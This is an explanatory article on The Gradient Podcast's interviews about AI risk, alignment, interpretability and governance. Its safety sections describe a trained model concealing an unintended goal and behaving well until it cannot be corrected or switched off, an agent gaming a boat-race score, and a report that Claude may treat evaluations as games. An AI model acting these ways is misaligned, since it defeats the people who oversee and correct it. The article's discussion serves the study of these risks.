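# The Gradient Podcast's interviews on AI safety, ethics and governance

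## The podcast, its host and the record of its interviews

*The Gradient Podcast* is a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence. Daniel Bashir hosts it, and podcast apps list it as *The Gradient: Perspectives on AI*. It grew out of *The Gradient*, an online magazine whose volunteer staff publish writing from the machine-learning community. In the magazine, Bashir promises "deeply researched, technical interviews with experts thinking about AI and technology". Most of his guests are researchers at universities or technology companies, and many of the others are journalists, founders or independent writers.

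The show covers many subjects besides AI safety. In 2024, for example, Bashir interviewed a historian of the Chinese typewriter and the founder of a company that automates circuit board design. A few terms recur in the show's conversations about the dangers of AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society want it to. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

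### How an episode works

A typical episode has one guest and runs for about an hour and a half. Bashir released 43 interviews between January 2024 and January 2026, and 40 of them had a single guest. Thirty-eight lasted at least an hour. The shortest ran for 42 minutes, and the longest, with the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, ran for two hours and 53 minutes.

Bashir publishes show notes with each interview, which usually consist of a short introduction, a biography of the guest, a timestamped outline and a list of links. Judging by the outlines, he tends to open with how the guest came to the field and then work through the guest's papers, often one at a time.

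His interview of May 2024 with David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is an extreme case. Bashir split it into about 70 headings, or one for every two minutes of talk. The first hour and a half goes to Thorstad's papers on how people with limited time and mental capacity ought to reason. At 1:37:47 the outline reaches his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", the hypothesis being that AI which improves itself will quickly come to far exceed human intelligence. A paper on the mathematics of existential risk follows about a quarter of an hour later. A listener who came for the AI risk would have to skip two thirds of the episode to find it, and the episode's title, "Bounded Rationality and the Case Against Longtermism", doesn't mention AI at all. (Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.)

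### The magazine and the slowdown

The magazine dates from about 2018, and its newsletter and podcast from about 2020. These are estimates based on a November 2024 announcement, in which Bashir and two colleagues, Hugh Zhang and Andrey Kurenkov, said the magazine was around six years old and the podcast about four. The accompanying 34-minute recording discusses how *The Gradient* began, starting just before the two-minute mark. Bashir was interviewing by 2022, since he links to a conversation he had that year with Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI regulations.

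The magazine also covered AI safety. The announcement listed five favourite articles, including "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve" and "The Artificiality of Alignment". Bashir wrote beside the second that he hadn't mentioned it in the recording but that it belonged on the list.

The announcement was mainly meant to explain cuts. *The Gradient* took in a little money through Substack, the newsletter platform that hosts it. The team spent it on tool subscriptions and tried to pay themselves from what was left. Bashir admitted that at least some of them were "running on fumes". The magazine would stop taking pitches for unwritten drafts, though the editors would still consider finished pieces. The newsletter would continue, with a new section for articles from the community. Bashir would keep making the podcast at a slower pace and eventually move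 it away from *The Gradient*, because its range had become broader than the magazine's.

By then the podcast had already slowed. Bashir had released an interview every Thursday for 42 weeks, from 30 November 2023 to 12 September 2024. He released two more at fortnightly intervals, then none in the six weeks before the announcement. Two interviews followed in December 2024 and only one in 2025, with the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind in late November. On 22 January 2026 Bashir released a review of the year's AI news with the investor Nathan Benaich, a regular guest at the turn of the year. That episode was still at the top of the podcast's Apple Podcasts listing in early June 2026. The move away from *The Gradient* hadn't happened by January, as the notes to the Benaich episode still include an invitation to subscribe to the magazine's Substack.

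The slowdown limits the interviews' value as evidence about AI. Nearly all of the recent ones date from 2024, when the available models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The guests' views on what AI could or couldn't do reflect that period, and AI has changed a great deal since. Their arguments about ethics and reasoning under uncertainty have probably aged better.

### Counting the interviews on AI safety, ethics and governance

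The episode numbers understate how much the show has produced. Bashir used 122, 129 and 136 twice each, and the announcement has no number. The January 2026 episode is numbered 144, but Bashir's listing on Castbox, another podcast app, already had 148 items when Gabriel's interview was the newest. The January episode brings the total to 149, about 105 of which came out before 2024.

Of the 43 interviews since then, 41 are from 2024, one is from 2025 and one is from 2026. Seventeen of them (40 per cent) deal with AI safety or a related subject, counting every interview whose title or outline names AI risk or safety, alignment, interpretability, ethics, regulation or governance. The list below gives the wording that qualifies each one.

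| Date | Guest | Length | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Feb 2024 | Subbarao Kambhampati, computer scientist, Arizona State University | 1 h 59 min | "Interpretability" (title) |
| 15 Feb 2024 | Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic* | 1 h | "risks from synthetic media in journalism" |
| 22 Feb 2024 | Cameron Jones and Sean Trott, cognitive scientists, UC San Diego | 1 h 59 min | "Internal mechanisms, interpretability" |
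| 29 Feb 2024 | Sasha Rush, computer scientist, Cornell University | 54 min | "Controllability and safety" |
| 18 Apr 2024 | Sasha Luccioni, AI and climate lead, Hugging Face | 1 h 3 min | "benchmarking for AI ethics" |
| 2 May 2024 | David Thorstad, philosopher, Vanderbilt University | 2 h 19 min | "moral mathematics of existential risk" |
| 23 May 2024 | Seth Lazar, philosopher, Australian National University | 1 h 50 min | "AI safety / catastrophic risk concerns" |
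| 27 Jun 2024 | Kristin Lauter, mathematician, Meta | 1 h 17 min | "Interpretability / encoding information about secrets" |
| 4 Jul 2024 | Dan Hart and Michelle Michael, New South Wales Department of Education | 1 h 14 min | "Value alignment for NSWEduChat" (the department's chatbot) |
| 11 Jul 2024 | David Pfau, research scientist, Google DeepMind | 2 h 1 min | "interpretability and findings on eigenfunctions" |
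| 8 Aug 2024 | Pete Wolfendale, independent philosopher | 2 h 53 min | "Neural net interpretability and intervention" |
| 5 Sep 2024 | Davidad Dalrymple, programme director at ARIA, a British research funding agency | 1 h 21 min | "Provably Safe AI" (title) |
| 12 Sep 2024 | Meredith Ringel Morris, director for human-AI interaction research, Google DeepMind | 1 h 38 min | "Pluralistic value alignment" |
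| 10 Oct 2024 | Jacob Andreas, computer scientist, MIT | 1 h 53 min | "Mechanistic interpretability and reading tea leaves" |
| 26 Dec 2024 | Nathan Benaich, investor, Air Street Capital | 1 h 49 min | "The regulatory landscape" |
| 26 Nov 2025 | Iason Gabriel, philosopher, Google DeepMind | 59 min | "Value Alignment" (title) |
| 22 Jan 2026 | Nathan Benaich | 1 h 1 min | "AI regulation" |

Counting words is a crude method that includes some interviews it shouldn't and misses others. Lauter and Pfau use "interpretability" as a technical term in talks about cryptography and geometry, and in Lauter's case the heading covers 35 seconds. Without these two, the share falls to 35 per cent. The count also misses four interviews that touch on the same subjects in different words. For instance, the historian Benjamin Breen discussed why "doomerism" about AI appeals to people, and the roboticist Eric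 Jang talked about AI in the military. With all four included, the share would be 49 per cent.

The share is much smaller when measured by time, which is a better measure than vocabulary. The outlines show that seven interviews, or 16 per cent, clearly spend ten minutes or more on one of these subjects: those with Kambhampati, Thorstad, Lazar, Dalrymple and Gabriel, and the two with Benaich. Wolfendale's interview qualifies only if his critique of longtermism counts, and Andreas's only if one adds his discussion of whether language models contain models of the world. Rush's thoughts on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what a network computes, take up 80 seconds. So the show has a handful of long, serious interviews on AI safety, ethics and governance, and a larger number in which Bashir raises the subject in passing with someone who works on something else.

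### What the show notes can support

The feed has audio files for these interviews but no transcripts, so the show notes are the main written record of them. The notes are reliable on each interview's guest, date and length, and on the subjects discussed and their order. The timestamps are a little imprecise. In the outline for Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, they run backwards at one point, from 1:40:00 to 1:37:05, and in Thorstad's outline two headings have the same timestamp.

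The notes are much less clear about who said what. Thompson's outline includes the heading "Stop trying to build AGI" near the end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, though guests define it differently. The heading could be Thompson's advice to the industry, or a slogan that Bashir asked him about and that he may have rejected. Nothing else in the notes shows which it was.

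Bashir's jokes cause a similar difficulty. From the spring of 2024 he wrote his introductions in the first person, usually with a short list of topics. One of the topics listed for Thorstad is "why EA epistemics suck (ok, it's a little more nuanced than that)". EA is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good and has funded much AI safety work. Thorstad criticizes how the movement arrives at its beliefs, so the joke broadly reflects his position, but the wording is Bashir's and it would be a mistake to quote it as Thorstad's verdict.

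Direct quotations are rare. Two of the 43 sets of notes open with a passage in quotation marks. One is from Joss Fong, a video journalist, and the other is from the writer Venkatesh Rao, who warns that people who slide from ordinary generality to godlike powers "start thinking of the word 'general' in completely unhinged ways". Lazar's notes open with a line about mistaking one's experience of current technology for pure reasoning, but Bashir printed it without quotation marks or a name. The line is most likely Lazar's, but the recording would need to be checked before attributing it to him.

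The links are more useful. Where Bashir links a guest's paper and the outline follows its argument, the paper is good evidence of the guest's position before the interview, but not of what the guest conceded, sharpened or dropped over the next two hours. Bashir also titles the list for Thorstad's interview "Papers mentioned/read", which doesn't separate the papers they discussed from those Bashir had only read to prepare.

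The notes convey almost nothing of the interviews' tone. Only the audio can show whether Bashir pressed a guest on a weak point and whether the guest had an answer.

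## Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: safety researchers and their critics

The podcast's first interview on whether AI could end humanity was episode 9, released on 3 September 2021. The guest was Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. The interview covered AI safety, the alignment problem and humanity's chances of surviving superintelligent AI. The first line of the episode notes mistakenly names the previous week's guest, Yannic Kilcher. The notes don't name the host, but Bashir was almost certainly the interviewer, because he posted them and wrote that Hubinger "joined me".

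### The case for concern

The notes for Hubinger's episode have no outline, so the 75-minute recording is the only source for what he told Bashir. His best-known work of the period is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper he wrote with four colleagues. Developers train a neural network by rewarding good behaviour and adjusting the network until it behaves well, rather than by writing goals into it. The network could therefore end up with a goal they didn't intend that still produces good behaviour in training. If it understood its situation, it would have a reason to keep behaving well until nobody could correct it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system much more capable than people could become dangerous without anyone intending it.

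Two guests in 2022 worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrey Kurenkov, who hosted many of the early episodes, interviewed Leahy, an alignment researcher who had co-founded the open research group EleutherAI, in The Gradient's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022). The Gradient's *Stuart Russell* (2022), released that October, is an interview with the co-author of the most popular AI textbook. Russell's book *Human Compatible* argues that a machine certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A machine unsure of what people want would treat their attempt to switch it off as evidence that it had made a mistake, and would let them. Russell has little time to defend this argument in the interview, which spends less than eight of its 71 minutes on the book, under an outline heading that begins "A very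 short shrift".

### Dalrymple's plan for provable safety

Bashir's September 2024 interview with Davidad Dalrymple contains the fullest statement of both the case for concern and a possible remedy. At the time, Dalrymple ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. The interview's outline moves from his AGI forecasts to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is true, nobody can assume that a highly intelligent machine will be kind. The second half of the interview covers how to get useful work out of such a machine anyway.

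Dalrymple and his co-authors, Russell among them, call the approach Guaranteed Safe AI. People first write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI's work will affect. They add a safety specification, a precise statement of the outcomes they will accept. The AI then proposes a plan or a piece of software, which is used only if a verifier proves that it keeps the modelled world within the specification.

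Suppose an AI has to write the controller for a water tank that overflows at 900 litres. In the model, 8 to 12 litres flow in each minute, and the pump removes 20 litres a minute when it is on. The specification is that the level must never reach 900 litres. The AI proposes to run the pump during any minute that starts with 800 litres or more in the tank.

The verifier can prove that this works from any starting level below 812 litres, without any information about the AI's goals. If the tank holds less than 800 litres, the level can rise by at most 12 in a minute, so it stays below 812. If it holds 800 or more, the pump is on and the level falls by at least 8. In both cases the level is still below 812 at the start of the next minute, so the same reasoning applies to every minute after that.

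If a storm sends in 30 litres a minute, the pump can't keep up, and the tank overflows about ten minutes after passing 800 litres, even though the proof is correct. Inaccurate world models are the obvious objection to the plan, and Bashir and Dalrymple spent about six minutes on them. Dalrymple's published answer is that a model should include ranges wide enough to cover what its builders don't know. If engineers allowed for 40 litres a minute, this controller would fail the check, and the AI would have to propose a bigger pump. A monitor should also compare the model with events as they happen, and switch to a simple fallback, such as closing the inlet, when the two diverge.

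That is a good answer for water tanks, because engineers know what can flow into one, but it is much weaker for an economy or an ecosystem. Wide enough ranges would rule out most useful actions, and no range covers an effect that nobody thought to include in the model.

The specification is also a problem. Dalrymple relies on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which is roughly that a list of constraints people can understand would be enough for safety, without a full theory of human values. This may be true, but nobody has written the list.

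### What became of the programme and of Dalrymple's estimate

By 2026 Dalrymple had given up on the plan as humanity's main protection. Nathan Labenz, host of another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, interviewed him that July, and StationLM's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) is a machine transcript of the conversation. Dalrymple recalled predicting in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, while Leahy had expected 30 to 60. He now thought even the shorter schedule was "kind of too late".

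Dalrymple also thought the plan had failed politically. It depended on everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous agreeing to use AI only in this way. He pointed to a late 2025 Reuters report about a Chinese effort to break the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that once such an effort was credible, a mutual slowdown was no longer in each side's interest.

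Labenz said he always struggled to get from small proofs to large-scale safety. Dalrymple replied that narrow things could be verified. For a factory that makes protective masks, a proof would need to show only that the robots make masks and nothing else, not that some genetic sequence is harmless. This is a sensible use of proofs, but much more modest than the plan Dalrymple described to Bashir.

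The programme has narrowed in a similar way. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the second phase of its machine-learning work just before applications closed. The programme's leaders now expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary capabilities "soon by default", and would more likely than not have selected no team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the new focus as mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In her profile for MATS, a research training programme, Ammann describes a toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" can use to produce formally verified software, microelectronics and control systems. ARIA was still inviting proposals in August 2026.

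Dalrymple has become less hopeful about the plan, but his estimate of the risk has fallen even further. The title of The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Alignment with Awakening* puts his probability of doom at 5 per cent. The episode's introduction, written by the AI model Fable 5, puts it in "the 70s in 2022" and under 5 per cent now.

He explains his reasons most clearly in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a natural concept of goodness. From about 2016 he took AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as strong evidence that strategic ability can come without moral ability. He still thinks it can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent, and that this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

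The 5 per cent figure is weak evidence for anyone else, because much of it rests on Dalrymple's private conversations with models. According to Fable 5, he said he couldn't pass that evidence on and warned listeners not to change their views just because he was convinced.

The same conversation includes contrary evidence. Labenz asked why Claude, which many people consider the best-aligned model, plays ruthlessly in business simulations. Dalrymple blamed a training technique in which Anthropic tells the model that it is in an evaluation where breaking things is good. He thinks the model learns that evaluations are games and therefore don't count. If he is right, good behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another, which is close to Hubinger's original worry.

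Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist who was on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety, had reached a milder view three years earlier. Bashir released their interview in May 2023 as "Against AI Doomerism". Aaronson noted in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that Bashir chose the title, and called his own views "a bit more complicated". The last ten minutes of the interview cover his "reform" position on alignment, and he had also discussed his approach with Filan (2023) on the podcast *AXRP* a month earlier. Reformers, in Aaronson's sense, worry about people misusing AI at least as much as about AI with goals of its own. They expect warning signs before a disaster and prefer problems that researchers can test now. Aaronson's example was watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that software can recognize the text later.

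### Thorstad against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis, which lies behind many of the most dramatic scenarios. It assumes that each AI will design a better one and that the gains will compound. Thorstad's interview with Bashir gives the subject 16 minutes, and the paper they discussed, "Against the singularity hypothesis", attacks the compounding:

1. The hypothesis predicts fast, accelerating growth over a long stretch. That is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually good evidence.
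2. Good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.
3. Progress needs several inputs, and the slowest one sets the pace. Faster thinking doesn't help much if an experiment still takes a month.
4. Chips, energy and money are finite, so no growth of this kind can continue indefinitely.
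5. More computing power doesn't bring a proportionate gain in intelligence. Exponential growth in hardware has often produced only steady, linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the hypothesis by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad's second and fifth premises are reasons to doubt that assumption.

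Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down depends heavily on the rate of diminishing returns. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first generation took 12 months to build. If each new generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and progress accelerates until it reaches some physical limit. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

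By late 2026 AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. ARIA's cancelled research phase is a minor example of a funder acting on that trend. The trend weakens Thorstad's second premise more than the others. Bloom's figures are about human researchers, who take decades to train, whereas a laboratory can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. The hypothesis is more plausible now than when Thorstad spoke to Bashir.

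The hypothesis isn't established, though. Eighteen times as many researchers only kept chip progress roughly steady, and AI research could turn out the same way. Evidence for the hypothesis would be a shrinking interval between advances of equal size, after allowing for the extra money and chips. Refuting it wouldn't settle the question of catastrophe, because a large number of systems no smarter than good human experts could still do plenty of harm.

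Arjun Ramani of *The Economist* and Zhengdong Wang of Google DeepMind take the point about bottlenecks further in their September 2023 interview, which follows the argument of their Gradient essay, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. Steam, electricity and the internet all changed the world, yet trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year. Bottlenecks would help to explain that. If AI made 80 per cent of the work in a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only five times faster.

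The interview also discussed the worry that the argument "proves too much", since it seems to rule out all past innovation. A better objection is that earlier inventions didn't do research themselves, so their record may be a poor guide to AI. The essay is also about economic growth, and someone could use AI to make a pathogen without visibly affecting growth beforehand.

### The arithmetic of existential risk

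Thorstad's other argument assumes that the risk is high. Many longtermists believe both that humanity faces a serious danger of extinction and that reducing the danger this century has astronomical value. Thorstad thinks these beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a long future requires surviving the risk in every century, not only this one.

If the risk of extinction is a constant 20 per cent per century, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first century, a 64 per cent chance of surviving two, and so on. The sum of these chances is the expected number of full centuries humanity will survive. For a constant risk *r*, the sum is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4 centuries at 20 per cent and 9 at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in five billion.

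If people eliminated all the risk in this century but none in later ones, expected survival would rise from 4 centuries to 5, or from 9 to 10. The gain is one century whatever the constant risk is. Most efforts would achieve less because of what Thorstad calls background risk, the risk that an intervention doesn't reduce. If AI accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk, removing this century's AI risk entirely gains a quarter of a century.

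Longtermists reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. This changes the result enormously, as some invented figures show:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected full centuries | Gain from removing all of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 4 | 1 |
| 10% forever | 9 | 1 |
| 20% this century, then 5% | 16 | 4 |
| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 800 | 200 |
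| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | about 111 | about 28 |

The reply therefore works only if the danger passes soon and the risk then falls very low and stays there. Even a fall to 5 per cent, which would be a great achievement, would leave the gain at four centuries. Some longtermists expect a well-aligned superintelligence to provide this lasting safety, but their case then depends on a forecast about AI that is at least as uncertain as the forecast of catastrophe.

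Thorstad's arithmetic is correct, and it is a strong objection to treating astronomical value as the default. It is much less reassuring about AI itself, because a 20 per cent chance of extinction this century would threaten billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, which matters even to people who reject longtermism.

Pete Wolfendale appears to reject the longtermists' calculations, whereas Thorstad does them and gets a smaller answer. In August 2024, Wolfendale and Bashir spent about 18 minutes on "The Weight of Forever", Wolfendale's critique of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book defending longtermism. Most of that time went to "our rich deontological language", meaning the vocabulary of duties, rights and obligations. Wolfendale seems to think that a view concerned with adding up future welfare can't capture what people mean by those words.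 Two shorter passages deal with the "opacity of desire" and with the book's account of history, which he links to technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change largely by itself. If desires are opaque even to the people who have them, it is doubtful that we can plan for the desires of people thousands of years from now.

### Looking inside the models

Much of the disagreement between Hubinger's worry and Dalrymple's new optimism would go away if researchers could read a model's goals directly. Kurenkov discussed early work towards this with Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage of Anthropic in August 2022. Much of the 46-minute interview covers induction heads, small mechanisms inside a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They help explain how a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. Researchers have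 since moved on to larger questions. In TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025), an Anthropic engineer described replacing dense parts of Claude with sparser, more readable ones, and finding that the model plans ahead when it writes poetry.

A section of Jacob Andreas's October 2024 interview is headed "Mechanistic interpretability and reading tea leaves", which suggests a reason for caution. The section lasts under four minutes, and the phrase could be his or Bashir's. An earlier passage, about a network that learned to play legal moves in the board game Othello, shows what the difficulty might be. Researchers could recover the state of the board from the network's internal activity, which looked like evidence that it had a coherent model of the game. Later analysis suggested it had a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local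 rules that together give mostly the right answer. If experts can disagree about what a small network has learned about Othello, they are some way from certifying that a frontier model has no hidden goals.

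## Whose values AI should follow, and how it should be regulated

Even if researchers could read a model's goals perfectly, they would still have to decide what those goals should be. Dalrymple's plan leaves the same question open, since somebody has to write the safety specification. Bashir took up the question most fully with Iason Gabriel, in an interview released on 26 November 2025. They discussed the political philosopher John Rawls and norms that people with different morals might share for 11 of the 59 minutes, and AGI and social power for 70 seconds.

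The notes link to five of Gabriel's papers, which form a fairly continuous argument. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates the technical problem of getting values into a machine from the normative problem of choosing them. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a score, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. Rights fit less easily, because a right forbids some acts however much good they would do.

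He also thought that weighing moral reasons was well beyond most systems of the time. Current models discuss such reasons fluently and developers train them on written principles, so that obstacle is smaller now and the choice of principles matters more.

### One request, six kinds of alignment

Gabriel lists six things that an AI system could align with. They call for different responses even to ordinary requests, though they sound alike in the abstract. Suppose a manager tells the AI assistant that runs her calendar to clear tomorrow so that she can finish the budget. Tomorrow she has three routine meetings, a hospital scan she has forgotten about, and a hearing at which a junior colleague will appeal against dismissal. She skipped her last two scans. She is the colleague's only witness and would be glad to miss the hearing. She also doesn't know that the finance department has postponed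 the budget deadline by a week.

| What the assistant follows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Cancels everything, including the scan |
| Her expressed intentions | Cancels the meetings and the hearing but keeps the scan, because she was thinking of work |
| Her revealed preferences | Cancels the scan too, because her past behaviour suggests she would rather not go |
| Her informed preferences | Keeps the meetings, because she would want them if she knew about the deadline, but still cancels the hearing |
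| Her interests | Keeps the scan even if she objects, and cancels the hearing, which does nothing for her |
| Moral values | Keeps the hearing, because her colleague needs the testimony |

Gabriel finds something wrong with each of the first five options. Following instructions literally can easily go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent ran up a high score by circling endlessly and never finished the race. Intentions can be malicious or based on mistakes. Behaviour is ambiguous, since fear, a busy schedule or indifference could each explain the missed scans. It can also reflect injustice, because people who have had very little often learn to want very little. Even a well-informed and perfectly logical person can want to harm someone. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal.

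He therefore prefers moral principles that leave people free to direct their assistants within limits, such as John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people do as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Under that principle, the manager could skip her scan but not the hearing.

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, gives another reason to distrust preferences. His paper "Value Capture", which he discussed with Bashir in June 2024, is about people who start with rich, rather vague values, such as being healthy or doing good research. They then get a simple measure from an institution or a gadget, such as a citation count or a number of steps, and in time pursue it instead. An assistant that learned from their behaviour would pursue the measure too. Benchmarks for AI ethics, which Sasha Luccioni discussed in her interview, could have the same effect on developers.

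### Principles for people who disagree

To decide whose moral values AI should follow, Gabriel asks which principles free and equal people could accept, as Rawls did about the terms for living together. He doesn't think the answer is to find the true moral theory, because someone who had found it still couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore mean imposing it on them. Rawls called this kind of lasting disagreement the fact of reasonable pluralism.

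The later part of *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explores three ways to find such principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights. A religious believer may support them because she thinks life is sacred, while her neighbour may support them because they make people better off. But the most widely supported rights give the least guidance. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to be attacked, but that right doesn't help a health service's AI decide which patients to see first. A right to health care would help more, but fewer governments accept it.

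Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to choose safety. He suggests more tentatively that they would also choose some human control. They might also insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people, in which case no system would count as aligned until it helped the world's poorest people.

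Voting is the third, and it has a well-known flaw, which is that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose a third of voters rank privacy first, then safety, then free speech. Another third rank safety first, then free speech, then privacy, and the rest rank free speech first, then privacy, then safety. Two thirds then prefer privacy to safety, two thirds prefer safety to free speech, and two thirds prefer free speech to privacy. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of mild conditions. Gabriel still sees a place for voting, because public endorsement gives principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't.

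*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he later wrote with a large group of colleagues, is more specific about what can go wrong. It considers four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It might manipulate users for the developer's benefit, or restrict them too much in the name of national security. It might also harm users or society without benefiting anybody. Cancelling the hearing would favour the user at someone else's expense.

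A lot depends on what counts as "disproportionately", and *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel, 2025), written with Geoff Keeling of Google, tries to explain where that standard comes from. The paper criticises the popular formula that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel thinks the formula gives too little guidance when an assistant's actions affect several people, and that it has the wrong kind of justification because it ignores the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects. The colleague has a claim on the manager's assistant even though she isn't its customer. Gabriel had already called for fair processes in 2020. The 2025 paper makes them the test, arguing that principles are the right target for alignment because a fair process produced them.

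### Does agreement hide the conflict?

Gabriel himself had concluded in 2020 that talk of a consensus might be premature. He discussed a survey of 84 AI ethics codes that found them converging on five principles, including transparency, privacy and fairness, but the words meant different things in different codes. Fairness, for example, can mean an unbiased procedure or a decent share of the profits. Companies had also written more of the codes than any other group, while Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in them.

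Written principles have the same weakness when developers use them to train models. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites recent findings that the stated principles conflict, or favour neither answer, in a substantial portion of the human judgments that developers use in training. Something else must then decide between the answers, and that choice may show up only in how the finished model behaves.

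I don't mean the objection to sink the whole approach.

Laws are also vague in borderline cases, yet courts manage to apply them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that people can agree on norms far more easily than on a scale that ranks every possible outcome. Neighbours can agree to keep quiet after eleven without agreeing on why noise is bad. However, courts publish their reasons and hear appeals, while an AI assistant makes the same kind of judgment millions of times without doing either.

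*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes keeping disagreement visible in the conversation. An assistant shouldn't simply echo a user's view on a contested question. If it disagrees, it should be able to hold its view under pressure, and if it gives way, the user should be able to tell whether it did so because of an argument or because the user kept insisting. Gabriel could accept all of this. The outline of his interview includes "democratic civility and agonism". Agonism is the idea that open conflict is a healthy part of democracy.

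The host, Bashir, has published his own objections. In *some notes on value alignment*, he calls himself "a big fan" of Gabriel's work but complains that Gabriel "largely brackets who controls the procedures". He thinks the approach would work if fairly benign people ran it. He also doubts that a procedure can settle disputes between people whose basic commitments have no common measure. A libertarian may regard taxing the gains from automation as a violation of property rights, while a socialist thinks displaced workers are owed the money. Without neutral ground, it matters even more who controls the procedure. The notes to Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, an episode of another podcast, raise the related question of how to choose a procedure when people disagree about which procedures are moral.

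Bashir's point about control is more damaging. Parliaments settle arguments about redistribution every year without agreeing on foundations, and voters who dislike the result can remove the government. Users can't remove the people who write an AI company's principles, including those at Gabriel's own employer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that such principles often come from private decisions by developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published theirs at length, which makes the principles easier to criticise but doesn't give the public a vote.

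In her September 2024 interview, Meredith Ringel Morris discusses pluralistic value alignment for less than two minutes and AGI for almost 15. "Levels of AGI", which she wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI would at least match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one would reach the top tenth. The paper rates autonomy separately, since a very capable system may still act only when someone asks it to. Regulators could use that distinction, because a rule based on autonomy alone would miss a powerful tool in the hands of a malicious user.

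### What governments want from AI

Some governments have answered Gabriel's question through regulation. Bashir interviewed Matt Sheehan about China in 2022 and has twice linked to Sheehan's later paper for the Carnegie Endowment, "China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made". China has regulated one technology at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms in 2021, then synthetic media and generative AI. Some rules protect workers, such as delivery drivers scheduled by algorithms. Others require generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

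Gabriel accepts that different societies may adopt different principles, but he doesn't accept that whoever governs a territory may decide how people there use AI. By that standard, a fair process would probably keep the protection for drivers but reject a compulsory official ideology.

In her December 2023 interview, Kathleen Fisher gave a military view of trustworthy AI. She directed the Information Innovation Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had invested more than $2 billion in AI research since 2018. That summer, about 200 people from companies, universities and government had attended DARPA's AI Forward workshops on trustworthy systems for national security. Fisher and Bashir discussed neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, and the trade-off between flexibility and guarantees. The aim resembles Dalrymple's. Such research could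 show that a system will do its job under attack, but not that the job is justified, which also depends on what is owed to the people a weapon is used against.

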